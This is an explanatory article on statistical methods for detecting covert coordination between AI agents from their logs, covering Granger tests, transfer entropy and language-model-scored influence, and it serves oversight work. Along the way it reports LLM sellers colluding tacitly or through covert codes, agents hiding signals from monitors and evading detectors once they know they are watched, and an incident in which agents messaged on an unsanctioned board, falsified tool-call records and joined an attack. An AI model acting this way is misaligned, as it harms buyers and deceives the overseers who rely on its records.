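# Detecting covert influence and coordination between AI agents from their interaction logs

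## What an interaction log shows and what an overseer wants to know

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task by reading inputs, writing messages and operating other software. Today it is usually built on a large language model. Agents that work in the same system can influence one another, sometimes in ways that the people responsible for them don't intend or notice. Detecting this influence from records of behaviour is a statistical problem. Economists and neuroscientists used the main tests for it long before anyone applied them to AI agents.

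*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which five sellers and five buyers, all language models, trade lots of metal over 30 rounds. A lot is worth $80 to every seller and $100 to every buyer, so the competitive price is $90. In each round a seller can post an ask (the price it wants) and send a message to the other sellers. In some sessions an overseer, also a model, scores those messages from 1 (no collusion) to 4 (high collusion). Now suppose that the messages are short public remarks and that the overseer has only the log. In round 12 seller A remarks that demand looks steady and raises its ask from $90 to $94. In round 13 seller B also raises its ask to $94. The overseer wants to know whether A's behaviour influenced B's and, if it did, whether the two are working together at the buyers' expense.

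Such questions now arise outside simulations. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by the evaluation group METR, reports that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another sent more than 70,000 messages and files over an unsanctioned message board in July. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the investigators had to work out from the records which agents had influenced which others.

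### What the log holds and what it lacks

An interaction log is a time-ordered record of agents' messages, tool calls and actions, with their timestamps. A tool call is an instruction to outside software, such as a database query, and its result. An action is a move that takes effect in the environment, here a bid or an ask. Raw logs record these in different formats, so an analyst first has to convert them to a common one. *CASPIAN* (2026), a monitoring system for groups of language-model agents, turns each entry into an event with a source agent, a target agent, a channel and content. This step takes some judgement even when the source is obvious, because the targets of A's public remark are all the agents that might have read it.

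Much of what shaped the agents' behaviour never enters such a log. The sellers in the metal market keep a private memory and a scratchpad for long-term strategy. If B has written "match A from now on" in its scratchpad, the overseer sees only that B matches A. Agrawal and colleagues used the sellers' private reasoning to score their intent to coordinate, but an outside overseer can seldom read that reasoning. In *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, Ghanem (2026) writes that when the agents belong to different companies, the monitor usually sees messages, tool calls and timing, often for only some of the agents. It has no access to the models' weights (their learned parameters), their activations (the internal signals while they run) or their private prompts.

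The records in a log may be incomplete or false. METR received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, far more than most overseers will have. The transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed approximate times and checked their method against 20 exact ones. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and in roughly 7% of them the agents had falsified some records of their own tool calls. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) reports similar problems in the log of a German wiki that agents had used as a message board. That log contained 14,591 page revisions under 3,103 labelled identities, and many deletions were not linked to the revision concerned. Timing errors are especially harmful when the aim is to find directed influence, meaning that one agent's next behaviour depends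 on another agent's past behaviour beyond what the first agent's own past explains. An analyst who cannot tell whether A or B acted first cannot determine the direction of influence.

### Four explanations for one pattern

Suppose the log is complete and accurate, and B repeatedly raises its price one round after A does. At least four situations can produce this pattern.

The simplest kind is open influence. B reads A's public ask and remark and decides that $94 is worth trying. Normally nobody is at fault, since competitors may look at each other's prices. But if A proposes that all sellers hold at $94 and B agrees, the sellers are fixing prices. This influence is just as open, so anyone who reads the messages will notice it without statistics.

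A's remark may instead use a covert code, a private convention that lets an ordinary-looking message carry a hidden instruction. "Demand looks steady" could mean "add four dollars next round". Information passes here too, but the overseer cannot tell from the text what it is. Ghanem gives the example of a procurement platform where rival suppliers' agents use the phrasing, timing or order of their bids to settle who wins each round, while each bid looks defensible on its own. Such a case involves fault, though it may be hard to assign. Ghanem also cites work in which hidden codes emerged from badly specified training rewards, and in that case the developer seems responsible.

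Tacit collusion needs neither an agreement nor a message. Over many rounds, A and B have each found that undercutting brings retaliation and that high asks do not, so both keep their asks high. Pricing algorithms can reach this outcome on their own, and *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) discusses the same outcome for language models that nobody designed to collude. The agents exchange no information except what their prices reveal. Buyers still pay more, and whether anyone is at fault is open to dispute because there is no agreement. Tacit collusion is also hard to separate cleanly from covert signalling. Agrawal and colleagues count it as tacit collusion when a seller lowers its ask by one cent to signal a wish to cooperate, but a one-cent move with an understood meaning is close to a code.

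Alternatively, A and B may have no contact at all. Both may receive the same bulletin about costs, with B acting on it a round later. Or both may run on the same model and respond to the same conditions in the same way, a possibility that Agrawal and colleagues raise for their own sellers. This is dependence through shared inputs or a shared model. No information passes between the agents, and neither has colluded.

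Prices alone will not distinguish these cases. Agrawal and colleagues ran ten sessions in which sellers could send messages and ten in which they could not. The average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap, so an overseer with only the trade prices would have had trouble telling which sellers were talking. The four situations are also not mutually exclusive, since two sellers can both follow the same bulletin and use a code.

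### Measuring dependence and judging a detector

A first step is to measure how closely the two sellers' moves go together. Mutual information does this in bits, as the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A;B) = H(B) − H(B|A)

Here H(B) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of B's move, which is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all possible moves, where p is the probability of each move. H(B|A) is the uncertainty that remains once A's move is known. *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* (Timme and Lapish, 2018) uses the example of two linked coins, each fair by itself, that land the same way 80% of the time. If the sellers' moves follow the same pattern, with "raise" and "lower" in place of heads and tails, B's move has 1 bit of uncertainty when A's move is unknown. Knowing A's move reduces this to 0.8 × log₂(1/0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2), or about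 0.72 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.28 bits. This figure has no direction, since B's move gives exactly as much information about A's. It also doesn't distinguish between kinds of relation, so sellers who moved in opposite directions 80% of the time would have the same mutual information.

Conditional mutual information is mutual information calculated with a third variable already known. Suppose the cost bulletin points up or down with equal odds in each round, and each seller independently follows it 90% of the time. The sellers then move together in 82% of rounds (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so their moves share 0.32 bits of mutual information even though they have never been in contact. Once the bulletin is known, B's move has 0.47 bits of uncertainty left and A's move removes none of it, so the conditional mutual information is zero. The analyst needs the bulletin to do this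 calculation.

Real logs are short, and some agreement will arise by luck. The usual guard against this is the p-value, which Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, define as the probability that the test statistic would be at least as large as its observed value if every assumption of the statistical model were correct. Suppose B moves the same way as A in nine rounds out of ten. If the sellers moved independently, with even odds of going up or down in each round, they would match in nine or more rounds with probability 11/1,024, a p-value of about 0.011. The data would therefore be unusual if all the assumptions held, but the p-value is not the probability that the sellers are independent. Greenland and colleagues stress that a small p-value does not show which assumption is wrong. Here the missing bulletin is enough to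 explain the matches, because two honest sellers who follow it would match in at least nine of ten rounds with a probability of 44%.

An overseer who checks many sessions needs to know how often a detector flags honest ones. The share of honest sessions it flags is its false-positive rate, and the share of collusive sessions it catches is its power. If 10 of 1,000 sessions are collusive, a detector with a false-positive rate of 5% and a power of 90% flags about 50 of the 990 honest sessions and 9 of the collusive ones, so roughly five in six flags are false. Ghanem's proposed detector would hold the false-positive rate to 1% or 0.1%, and at 0.1% it would flag about one of the honest sessions. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* quotes the researcher Carissa Cullen on a language model that her team used as a judge. When told to look for suspicious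 behaviour, it marked every run as collusion. A judge that does this misses no collusion, but its false-positive rate is 100%, so it is useless for telling collusive runs from honest ones.

Both rates depend on where the overseer sets the threshold for an alarm. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If three collusive sessions score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two honest ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the collusive session scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00 for detectors that read the activations of agents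 playing blackjack with a secret signal, though an overseer with only a log has no activations to read. A high AUROC does not guarantee a usable alarm. The paper mentions follow-up work in which agents knew that someone was monitoring them. The detectors still ranked the cases well, but the share of collusion caught at a fixed threshold could drop sharply.

### From prediction to accusation

The two best-known tests of directed influence are the Granger test and transfer entropy. The Granger test checks whether the past of one series improves the prediction of another beyond what the second series' own past provides, and transfer entropy measures a gain of this kind in bits. *One Thing Leads to Another* (Butler, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) classes both under "predictive causality". Most modern definitions of causation instead require that intervening to change the cause would change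 the effect. A passive test only analyses the log as recorded, so it involves no intervention.

One agent's actions can predict another's without influencing them at all. Suppose the cost bulletin reaches A one round before it reaches B, and B never looks at A's asks. A's asks will then predict B's very well, but replacing them with random numbers wouldn't change B's behavior. Prediction can also suggest influence in the wrong direction. Butler and colleagues give a pair of equations in which X drives Y and Y has no effect on X. Because Y's recent values carry a trace of X, X can be calculated from them, and a Granger test would indicate that Y influences X. Among agents, this kind of error could make the follower look like the leader.

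*Re-examining Granger Causality with Causal Bayesian Networks and Reichenbachs Principles* (2025) concludes that "temporal prediction alone is not causation", but that such tests can support a causal claim when the association remains after conditioning on the relevant histories. It is difficult to know which histories are relevant and to obtain them. According to Butler and colleagues, the standard forms of both tests assume that no unobserved process causes both series. That assumption is hard to meet for AI agents, because logs tend to omit possible common causes such as private prompts and a shared underlying model.

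Proving that one agent's action caused another's would not prove collusion. B may have raised its ask because A did, which often happens in ordinary competition. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) give the usual definition of collusion as a coordinated deviation from rules or norms by several actors seeking an advantage at the expense of others. Statistical dependence is relevant to whether the actors coordinated, but an accuser must also show which rule they broke and who was harmed, and that requires knowledge of the market and of the agents' instructions. An open admission in the messages would help, but overseers can't rely on getting one. In one of the environments that Rose and colleagues examined, the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. Without such an admission, Idowu and colleagues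 consider it nearly impossible to prove whether a language-model agent meant to coordinate or found a profitable pattern by chance.

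## How Granger tests and transfer entropy measure directed influence

Granger tests and transfer entropy both compare two predictions of what an agent will do next, one from the agent's own past and one that also uses a second agent's past. The Granger test measures the improvement by how much the prediction errors shrink, and transfer entropy measures it in bits.

### The Granger test

In 1956 the mathematician Norbert Wiener proposed that one signal causes a second if the first signal's past helps to predict the second. One of his examples was the morning temperatures in Albany and Boston. Weather there usually moves from west to east, so Albany's past temperatures should help to forecast Boston's. The economist Clive Granger learned of this work in 1959 and developed it into a definition with a testing procedure (Amblard and Michel, 2012, *The relation between Granger causality and directed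 information theory*).

In *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, Granger (1969) defines series A as causing series B if the best prediction of B from all available information has a smaller error variance than the best prediction from all that information except A. Taken literally, this definition requires all the information in the universe, so Granger used a chosen set of series instead. Every result is therefore relative to that set, and Granger warned that leaving out a relevant series could produce "spurious causality".

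In practice an analyst fits two regressions, which predict a value as a weighted sum of earlier values and choose the weights that minimise the squared errors. Take the two sellers in the metal market and ask whether A's asks influence B's. The restricted regression predicts B's ask in round t from B's own last p asks:

B(t) = c + a₁B(t−1) + … + aₚB(t−p) + e(t)

The full regression adds A's last p asks:

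B(t) = c′ + a₁′B(t−1) + … + aₚ′B(t−p) + b₁A(t−1) + … + bₚA(t−p) + u(t)

Here p is the number of lags, c and c′ are constants, and e(t) and u(t) are the errors. If A has no directed influence on B, all the b weights are zero. The full regression can never fit the same data worse than the restricted one, because it could always set the b weights to zero. A smaller error therefore proves nothing by itself, and the analyst has to ask whether the error fell by more than useless extra weights would have achieved. The F statistic answers this:

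F = ((RSS_r − RSS_u)/p) / (RSS_u/(T − 2p − 1))

RSS_r and RSS_u are the sums of squared errors of the restricted and full (unrestricted) regressions, and T is the number of rounds predicted. The numerator is the reduction in error per added weight. The denominator is the full regression's remaining error divided by T − (2p + 1), the number of rounds minus the number of values fitted in that regression.

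Suppose the overseer predicts 200 rounds with two lags and finds squared errors of 120 without A's past and 110 with it. The reduction is 10, or 5 per added weight. Dividing 5 by the remaining error per degree of freedom, which is 110/195 or about 0.564, gives an F of about 8.9. The overseer compares this value with the null distribution, the values F takes when there is no influence. With these numbers of rounds and lags, F exceeds about 3.0 in 5% of such cases and reaches 8.9 in about 2 out of 10,000. If the test's assumptions hold, A's past asks help predict B's.

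The overseer should then swap the sellers' roles and run the test again, because influence in one direction doesn't rule out influence in the other. Granger calls it feedback when both are present. Two sellers who keep reacting to each other's asks should show feedback.

A large F also doesn't mean a strong influence. Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava (2026), in *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy*, distinguish F from the strength of influence, which they measure as the proportional rise in error variance when the analyst leaves out the source. In the example, this rise is 10/110, or about 9%. If the log were ten times as long and the errors grew in proportion, the rise would still be about 9%, but F would be about 91.

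### What the Granger test assumes

The regressions use the same weights for the whole log, so the agents' behaviour has to be stable over time. This assumption fails if sellers are still learning the market in the first ten rounds, or if a developer updates one agent's model halfway through. Granger notes that causality in such series may exist at some times and not at others, so an average over the whole log can hide a short period of influence.

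The standard test also checks only for linear relations. In a simple example from Amblard and Michel, one series depends on the square of another, whose values are random and symmetric around zero. The linear correlation between them is zero, so a linear Granger test misses the dependence. A seller would behave like this if it raised its asking price after any large move by its rival, whether up or down.

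The number of lags has to be large enough to cover the delay. If A influences a third seller, who influences B a round later, A's effect on B takes two rounds, and a test with one lag can miss it. But each extra lag adds two weights to the full regression, and short logs have too little data to estimate many weights reliably. Analysts usually choose the number of lags with a criterion that rewards a better fit and penalises extra weights.

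Finally, the log must record events in their true order and often enough. If A influences B after one minute but the log has one entry every two minutes, their moves can appear simultaneous. According to Granger, slow recording can also make one-way influence look like feedback. He expected many apparently instantaneous effects in economics to disappear with more frequent data. AI agents can exchange several messages within a second, so an analyst who groups their events into rounds may create the same problem.

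### Transfer entropy

A regression needs numbers, but much of what agents do consists of choices, such as accepting an offer or calling a tool. Transfer entropy can handle these because it depends only on probabilities. Schreiber (2000), who introduced the measure in *Measuring Information Transfer*, wanted to separate information that two systems exchange from information that they share because of a common history or input. His definition is equivalent to a conditional mutual information:

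TE(A→B) = I(B(t); A's past | B's past) = H(B(t) | B's past) − H(B(t) | B's past, A's past)

Transfer entropy from A to B is the uncertainty about B's next move given B's own past, minus the uncertainty given both B's past and A's. The analyst decides how much of each past to include. If too little of B's past is included, the measure may attribute to A what B's older moves would have predicted. *Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification* (2013) therefore recommends, in general, using an unlimited history for B, but real logs are finite.

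Suppose A tosses a fair coin each turn and plays the result. B copies A's previous move 80% of the time and plays the opposite otherwise. B's past moves don't help predict its next one, because A's tosses are independent, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Knowing A's previous move reduces it to 0.722 bits, the same as for the two linked coins that land the same way 80% of the time. The transfer entropy from A to B is therefore 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits per turn. From B to A it is zero, because A's tosses don't depend on B and the uncertainty about the next one is 1 bit whatever B has done. The mutual information of the linked coins was also 0.278 bits, but mutual information is the same in both directions.

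Delayed mutual information, calculated between A's previous move and B's next one, is a simpler measure of direction than transfer entropy, but it was less reliable in a simulation by Schreiber. He used a row of 100 units in which each unit could influence only its neighbour on one side. Transfer entropy against the true direction stayed consistent with zero however strong the influence was. Near one strength, delayed mutual information was above zero in both directions, which made the one-way influence harder to see. At exactly that strength, the units settled into a repeating two-step cycle and exchanged no new information, yet delayed mutual information was a full bit, while transfer entropy was zero. Similarly, two sellers who each alternate between high and low asks out of habit have one bit of delayed mutual information and no transfer entropy, because B's own past already predicts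 B perfectly.

The transfer entropy is also zero if the two sellers alternate because they have agreed to take turns winning the sale, so a zero does not rule out collusion. Granger accepted the same limit in 1969, when he wrote that a series exactly predictable from its own past cannot have any other cause under his definition. Both measures can detect influence only in the part of B's behaviour that B's past leaves uncertain, so they miss a fixed rota agreed before the log began.

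Transfer entropy can also be large when A's move alone reveals nothing about B's. Suppose A tosses a fair coin each turn, and B reverses its previous move after heads and repeats it after tails. Neither A's toss nor B's previous move helps to predict B's next move on its own, but together they determine it, so the transfer entropy is 1 bit. *Information Flows?* (2015) objects that such influence belongs to no single source, and concludes that transfer entropy does not strictly measure the flow of information from one process to another. The objection is sound, but it matters less to an overseer who only wants to know whether B's behaviour depends on A's, as it clearly does here. The overseer would be wrong only to conclude that A had sent B one bit of information each turn.

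### When the two measures agree

Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, proved that the two measures are the same, up to a constant factor, when all the series are jointly Gaussian (that is, when the values at different times together follow a multivariate normal distribution). The uncertainty of a Gaussian variable depends only on its variance, so a reduction in uncertainty is just a reduction in error variance on a logarithmic scale:

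TE(A→B) = ½ log₂(error variance of the restricted regression / error variance of the full regression)

In the regression example, half of log₂(120/110) is about 0.063 bits per round. This is less than a quarter of the 0.278 bits in the coin example, but it was still statistically significant in the F test because there were 200 rounds.

Because of this equivalence, transfer entropy detects nothing extra when the series are roughly Gaussian, and the Granger test needs far less data. *Nearest-Neighbours Estimators for Conditional Mutual Information* (2024) calls transfer entropy the ideal approach when data are unlimited and the Granger test an approximation to it. The two measures can give different results when the data are not Gaussian. Barnett and colleagues note that in general a non-zero Granger measure implies a non-zero transfer entropy, but the squared relation in Amblard and Michel's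 example shows that the reverse does not hold. Agents' moves are often far from Gaussian, since asks may stay at $94 for many rounds and then jump, and choices such as "accept" have no numerical scale.

Both measures also understate influence between agents that already move closely together. Cattafesta and colleagues show this for a linear system in which each step depends only on the one before. When the analyst drops A from the regression, B's own past takes over part of A's role, because the two are correlated. Only the remainder of A's effect shows up as lost accuracy. If ρ is the correlation between the two series at the same moment, then

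Granger strength = response strength × (1 − ρ²)

where the response strength is how much a typical change in A moves B at the next step, relative to the noise in B. At a correlation of 0.9 the Granger measure captures only 19% of the response. Additional variables in the regression can only widen the gap. When Cattafesta and colleagues analysed brain scans from ten people, the Granger measure fell 39% below the response with only the receiving region's activity held known, and 73% below it with all the other regions held known too. Their response strength comes from a fitted linear model rather than from an actual intervention on the brain, but the arithmetic would be the same for sellers. Two sellers whose asks have moved almost in step for 100 rounds are an obvious target for suspicion, and they are also the pair for which these measures are weakest. Dividing the Granger strength by 1 −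 ρ² corrects the understatement in principle, but it also magnifies any error in the estimate of ρ, and the magnification becomes very large as ρ approaches 1.

### Third parties and moves in the same turn

So far only two agents have been in the calculation. Conditional transfer entropy adds a third series C, which might be another agent or a shared input such as the cost bulletin:

TE(A→B | C) = H(B(t) | B's past, C's past) − H(B(t) | B's past, C's past, A's past)

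Suppose both sellers follow the bulletin 90% of the time, as before, but B follows it one round later than A. The transfer entropy from A to B is then 0.32 bits, even though B never looks at A. Conditioning on the bulletin reduces it to zero. Schreiber had already suggested conditioning on a known common driver, "if computationally feasible".

A conditional transfer entropy of zero from A to B can also mean that A influences B through C. If A instructs C and C instructs B, the ordinary transfer entropy from A to B is positive, but Amblard and Michel point out that it becomes zero after conditioning on C's past. An overseer who conditions on every other agent would therefore find the direct links but miss that A is giving the orders, so it makes sense to report both the ordinary and conditional values. Conditioning can also create dependence. Two independent quantities become dependent once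 their sum is known, so an analyst who conditions on the sellers' average ask may find a link between unconnected sellers.

Transfer entropy counts only A's past moves, so it misses any influence within a turn. The information theorist James Massey defined a measure in 1990 that includes it. Directed information adds up, over all n turns, what A's moves up to and including the current one reveal about B's current move, given B's past:

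I(Aⁿ→Bⁿ) = Σ I(A(1), …, A(i); B(i) | B(1), …, B(i−1))

*Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Hans Marko, who in the 1960s applied such measures to a recorded sequence of actions by two monkeys. In one pattern, which he called dictator behaviour, one monkey behaved less predictably and had more influence on the other.

For each turn, directed information is the sum of transfer entropy, computed with the full past, and a same-turn term. The same-turn term is the mutual information between A's and B's current moves once both pasts are known. Suppose A tosses its coin as before, but B sees the result and copies it 80% of the time within the same turn. The transfer entropy is zero in both directions, but the same-turn term is 0.278 bits, so the directed information from A to B is 0.278 bits per turn.

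The directed information from B to A is also 0.278 bits, because the same-turn term is symmetric. This term shows that the two moves are linked but not which came first, and it would also appear if both agents observed the same third party during the turn. The analyst has to get the order from outside the calculation. If the protocol always lets A speak before B, the analyst can attribute the whole term to A. If the log has precise timestamps, splitting each turn into two steps makes the same-turn effect an ordinary delayed one.

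Directed information also has a precise connection with intervention. Tsur and colleagues consider two processes, A and B, whose records contain every cause they share. They compare what B does when A happens to make a certain series of moves with what B would do if someone forced A to make them. The average difference equals the directed information from B's past to A. If A ignores B, the difference is zero, and the log alone shows what would happen to B if A behaved differently. Learning this from the log takes further work if A reacts to B. Logs of AI agents seldom record every shared cause, as this result requires.

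### Estimating transfer entropy from a log

All these definitions use true probabilities, which the overseer has to estimate. The simplest method is to count. For two agents with two possible moves each and one lag, there are eight combinations of B's next move, B's previous move and A's previous move. The overseer counts how often each occurs, divides by the total and puts the frequencies into the formula. For prices, the overseer first sorts the values into bins such as "raise", "hold" and "cut". Wide bins discard detail, such as the difference between a rise of one cent and a rise of four dollars, while narrow bins hold few observations each. Barnett and colleagues warn that simple binning often fails to converge to the right answer.

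Nearest-neighbour methods use distances between points instead of counts in bins. The analyst treats each turn as a point whose coordinates are B's next value, B's previous value and A's previous value, then measures the distance from each point to its k-th nearest neighbour, where k is a small number. Short distances indicate common combinations of values. The most widely used version comes from Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger. According to *Exact computation of Transfer Entropy with Path Weight Sampling* (2024), it reduces the bias of an earlier method by making errors in different parts of the calculation partly cancel, and several free software packages include it. A smaller k reduces the bias but increases the random variation, according to *Observational causality by states and interaction type for scientific discovery* (2025). The method suits continuous measurements. Counting is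 more natural for asks that repeat the same value for many rounds, because they produce many points at zero distance from one another.

Neural estimators train a network to estimate transfer entropy. In several earlier ones that *TREET* (2024) describes, the network searches for the maximum of a formula, which equals the divergence between two probability distributions. *TREET* itself uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and *TENDE* (2025) uses a diffusion model, a type best known for generating images. Such networks can in principle find complicated relations over long histories, and for text a language model can supply the predictions. They still need data, and Tsur and colleagues note that estimators that make fewer assumptions generally need more samples and offer fewer guarantees.

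### Why short logs show influence that is not there

Transfer entropy estimates based on counting are biased upward in small samples, and are almost always above zero even when the true value is zero. As with the two regressions, adding A's past can never make the fitted predictions worse on the same data, so every chance match between A's past and B's next move counts as information.

Barnett and Bossomaier (2012), in *Transfer Entropy as a Log-likelihood Ratio*, worked out the distribution of these chance values for large samples. Let B have a possible moves and A have b, with k lags for each, and let N be the number of turns predicted. When there is no influence, 2N times the estimate, in units of natural logarithms, follows a chi-squared distribution with

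d = (a − 1) × aᵏ × (bᵏ − 1)

degrees of freedom. The mean of a chi-squared distribution is d, so the average false reading is d/(2N) in natural units, or d/(2N ln 2) bits. For two moves and one lag, d is 2 and the bias is 1/(N ln 2) bits. For ten moves and one lag, d is 810. The table gives the average estimate, in bits, when the true transfer entropy is zero.

| Possible moves of each agent | Lags | d | N = 50 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
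|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.17 | 0.009 | 0.0009 |
| 3 | 2 | 144 | formula fails | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1 | 810 | formula fails | 0.58 | 0.06 |

For ten moves and 50 turns, the formula would give 11.7 bits, although the uncertainty about a ten-way choice can't exceed 3.3 bits. The large-sample theory no longer applies because there are 100 combinations of A's and B's previous moves, and 50 turns of random play reach only about 40 of them. About 30 of those occur just once. A combination that occurs once appears to determine B's next move completely, so the estimate is high whatever the agents are doing.

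An overseer can still detect strong influence in 50 turns with two moves and one lag. About 5% of logs without influence give an estimate above 0.086 bits, so that value can serve as the threshold. If B copies A 80% of the time, the true transfer entropy is 0.278 bits, and by Barnett and Bossomaier's approximation the test would detect the copying about 98% of the time. If B copies A only 60% of the time, the true value is 0.029 bits, the same as the average estimate from logs without influence. The test would then detect the copying in fewer than one log in four, and the overseer would need about 240 turns to raise the detection rate to 80%.

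The Granger test is also less likely to detect influence in short logs. If A's past reduced the squared error by the same proportion as before, from 120 to 110, but over 50 rounds instead of 200, F would be only about 2.0. That is below the threshold of about 3.2, so the result would not be significant even though the influence was just as strong.

Pooling sessions can help. Ten sessions of the metal market at 30 rounds each contain 290 rounds with a preceding round, which is enough for the 60% copier if the sellers behave alike in every session. Reducing the number of categories helps too. *MixBench-TS* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, keeps its nearest-neighbour calculation manageable by conditioning on only one past value of the target. It then averages the estimates from 100 sets of surrogate data, which are copies of the series altered to destroy the link between them, and subtracts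 that average from the original estimate. This removes the average bias but not the random variation around it. Cattafesta and colleagues used ten million time steps and a similar correction, but their binned estimates still departed from the theory when a series was very strongly autocorrelated, meaning that each value closely resembled the one before.

### Irregular timestamps

Agents rarely act at regular intervals. One may send five messages in a minute and then nothing for an hour. An analyst can number the events and ignore the gaps between them, but this discards any signal that an agent sends through the length of a pause. Dividing time into equal intervals keeps the gaps, but the interval length is hard to choose. If intervals last one minute, a message and a reply ten seconds later usually fall into the same one, and their order is lost. One-second intervals avoid this, but most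 of them are empty, and covering one minute of history takes 60 lags.

Event-time versions use timestamps directly. They model the rate at which B acts, first from the timing of B's own earlier actions, then with the timing of A's added. If B normally calls a tool once an hour but at six times that rate in the minutes after A posts a message, A's timing improves the prediction even when the messages are unreadable. Directed information also has a continuous-time form. Tsur and colleagues describe its definition, which divides the period into short intervals, applies the ordinary formula and takes the lowest value (strictly, the greatest lower bound) over all possible divisions. The definition requires a positive delay between one agent's action and the other's response. To measure that delay, the overseer needs timestamps with errors smaller than the delay.

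## Applying the tests to messages, tool calls and shared memory

Transfer entropy needs a value for each agent at each step. An asking price of $94 or a choice between "raise" and "cut" can be used directly, but an analyst must first turn a message such as "demand looks steady", a database query or a note in a shared file into a number or a category. The choice of encoding limits what the test can find. If the analyst records only whether A sent a message, the test may show that B reacts to A's messages in general, but not that B reacts to their content.

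Sorting messages into types such as "offer", "question" and "refusal" works when there are few types. With ten types, estimates based on counting are badly biased even after 1,000 turns, and many agent runs last only a few dozen turns. Reducing each message to a single score needs much less data. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026) describes earlier work that measured transfer entropy between social media users from the toxicity of their posts. However, a test based on toxicity would probably miss an instruction about prices.

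### Scoring messages with a language model

Goodall, Luppi and Mediano avoid categories and scores by using a language model to estimate the probability of whole messages. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so it can also calculate how probable an existing message was. Their measure, semantic transfer entropy, compares the probability of B's message when A's earlier messages are available with its probability when they are not:

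STE(A→B) = average of [log₂ p(B's message | B's past, A's past, others' past) − log₂ p(B's message | B's past, others' past)] / number of tokens

Suppose B writes a message of 20 tokens. The scoring model assigns it a log-probability of −80 bits with A's messages in its context and −114 bits without them. The difference is 34 bits, or 1.7 bits per token, so A's messages made each token about 3.2 times as probable by geometric mean.

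To withhold A's recent messages, Goodall and colleagues mask attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens to predict the next one. They leave the conversation intact and block only the connections from B's new message to A's recent messages. Deleting A's messages would be simplest, but B's earlier replies would then answer questions that no longer appear, and all the later text would move to a new position, which could change the predictions for reasons unrelated to A. The analyst needs a scoring model whose internals can be altered, such as the small open model LLaMA 3.2-3B, but doesn't need access to the agents, so an overseer with only a log of messages could use the method.

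Their most striking result comes from 300 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to give to charity. Semantic transfer entropy averaged 1.70 bits per token from persuader to persuadee and 0.05 in the other direction, and 98% of the conversations showed this imbalance. With two other scoring models, the averages were 1.70 and 0.11, and 2.61 and 0.12. The participants were people with openly assigned roles rather than colluding AI agents.

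The measure was also unrelated to whether the persuadee donated. It was lower in conversations where the persuader told personal stories. Goodall and colleagues suggest that a story does little to help predict what the listener will say next. High values may therefore show who asks the questions and sets the topic, rather than who changes the other's mind.

The imbalance was much smaller in dialogues that the AI model GPT-5-nano wrote about subjects such as politics and food. In 2,000 of them, one speaker was mentally flexible and the other rigid. The measure averaged 0.51 bits per token from the flexible speaker to the rigid one and 0.45 in the other direction. The starting speaker alternated between these dialogues, but the regression for the charity conversations controlled only for message length and general predictability, not for turn order. Who spoke first could therefore explain some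 of the large gap in the charity conversations.

GPT-5-nano wrote both sides of each dialogue in response to a single prompt, so no agent received a message from another. The measure was still about half a bit per token in each direction. Any coherent conversation will probably give a positive value, so an overseer would have to compare a suspicious pair of agents with ordinary pairs doing similar work.

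### What the scoring model's errors do

The formula uses the scoring model's probabilities in place of the true ones. An imperfect model needs more bits per message than an ideal predictor would, and the excess is a measure of its error (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). It follows from the formula that, on average,

estimated influence = true influence + error without A's messages − error with A's messages

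Errors that affect both calculations equally cancel, but if hiding A's messages makes the scoring model worse for some reason other than the lost information, the estimate is too high. Language models normally see their whole context, so they may predict badly when part of it is blocked. Goodall and colleagues compared masking with deletion on 325 arguments from student essays, and masking gave information estimates 5.4 to 5.8 bits per token higher than deletion did. They attribute the difference to changes in the position of the text and argue that semantic transfer entropy avoids it because both of its calculations use the same sequence. Using the same sequence addresses the cause they identified, but it doesn't show that a model with blocked attention predicts normally in other respects.

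Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, provide a partial check. Copies of an open model debated questions, and the team measured how far one copy's message moved another towards the sender's answer. They then blocked all later text from attending to the message. If blocking a message were the same as replacing it with neutral filler, it would remove 100% of the effect. It removed 132% in Llama-3.1-8B and 117% in Gemma-4-E4B, so blocking did more than remove the message's content. In Qwen3.5-9B it removed only 80%, because most of that model's layers carry information forward in a running state that an attention mask cannot block. Using an attention mask with a scoring model of this kind would therefore underestimate influence.

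Masking can also underestimate influence in an ordinary model. Goodall and colleagues block attention only from B's new message, so the scoring model still uses A's text when it processes B's earlier replies. Some of A's information can reach the new prediction through those replies. They think this leakage is probably small but did not measure it.

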